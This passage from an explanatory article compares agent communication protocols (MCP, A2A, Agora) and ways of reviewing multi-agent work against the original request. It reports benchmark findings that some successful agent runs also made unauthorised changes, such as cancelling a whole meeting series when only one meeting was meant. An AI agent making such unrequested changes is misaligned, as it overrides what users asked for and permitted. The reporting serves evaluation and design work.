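| What the protocol specifies | MCP | A2A | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|
| How messages travel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Message format | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to ask for clarification | No | Yes | Yes |
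| How to maintain shared context | No | Yes | Yes |
| How to verify the meaning | No | Partly | Yes |

These ratings come from reading the specifications, not from testing how agents behave. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the gap with a request to book a flight to Springfield. The message arrives intact and every field is valid, but it could mean Springfield, Illinois or Springfield, Massachusetts. A2A lets the receiving agent ask which one is meant, but the agent must first notice the ambiguity.

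Davis describes MCP as the layer that turns typed messages and action lists into enforceable contracts. Yuan and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee shared understanding. Both descriptions fit, because MCP can reject a booking with no destination but can't determine which Springfield the traveller meant.

### The cost of rigid formats

Language models are useful partly because they can handle requests that nobody planned for, but a fixed format may discard whatever doesn't fit. Protocols from the 1990s and early 2000s, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, gave messages formal meanings, but Yuan and colleagues say these protocols were often too rigid for open-ended settings. Similarly, the customer record in the EAIR experiment had no status option for a manager's tentative support.

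Davis replies that "not every step needs structure", as long as the outcome is on the list. The shop's agents could discuss a complaint in plain language and fill in a form only when they were ready to pay. This answers most of the objection, since a refund needs little more than an order, an amount and a reason.

Deciding which steps are consequential is harder. The customer record in EAIR looked like internal bookkeeping, but other agents relied on it to draft an email to the customer. A safer rule would be to give a fixed format to any fact that a later action depends on, and to include options such as "undecided" and "ask a person". Adding fields is not enough by itself, as it did not help in that experiment.

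Agora tries to combine both approaches. Agents begin in plain language, and when they expect to repeat an exchange, they write the agreed format and meaning in a document. They identify the document by its hash, a short code computed from its text. Later messages include the hash, so ordinary code can process them without a language model. If a request doesn't fit, the agents return to plain language and negotiate again.

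Any edit to the document changes its hash, so two agents can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same text, but not that they understand it the same way or that it is still current. Yuan and colleagues report that reusing these documents lowered costs in demonstrations, but cost doesn't measure how often the agents understood each other.

### Checking the result against the original request

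Finally, a person, a program or another agent can review the agents' work against the original request before anything irreversible happens. The reviewer needs the request itself, because a summary may omit the rule that the agents broke. In the shop, the reviewer could notice that the support agent had promised a refund for the 20 May order and that the refund agent had left that order out.

Checking only the final result can miss unwanted changes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included an unauthorised change, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one. Ambiguous tasks inflated that figure because they passed the goal check automatically, and without them it was 4.1%.

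The benchmark caught these extras by comparing every change with a list of permitted changes, which someone had to write for each task. People don't always agree on what belongs on such a list. Three reviewers judged a sample of changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, agreeing with the benchmark on 72 of those. They reached no majority on the rest of the sample.

A reviewer also can't enforce a rule that isn't in the request. When Huang and colleagues left out the constraints, every completed run broke at least one of them, and a reviewer working from the same request would have had no reason to object.

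A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agents may misread an instruction the same way they do. The independent check that corrected EAIR's outage report worked because the reviewer could consult evidence about what had happened. With "refund recent orders", a reviewer has no such evidence to consult until the manager decides which orders to include.
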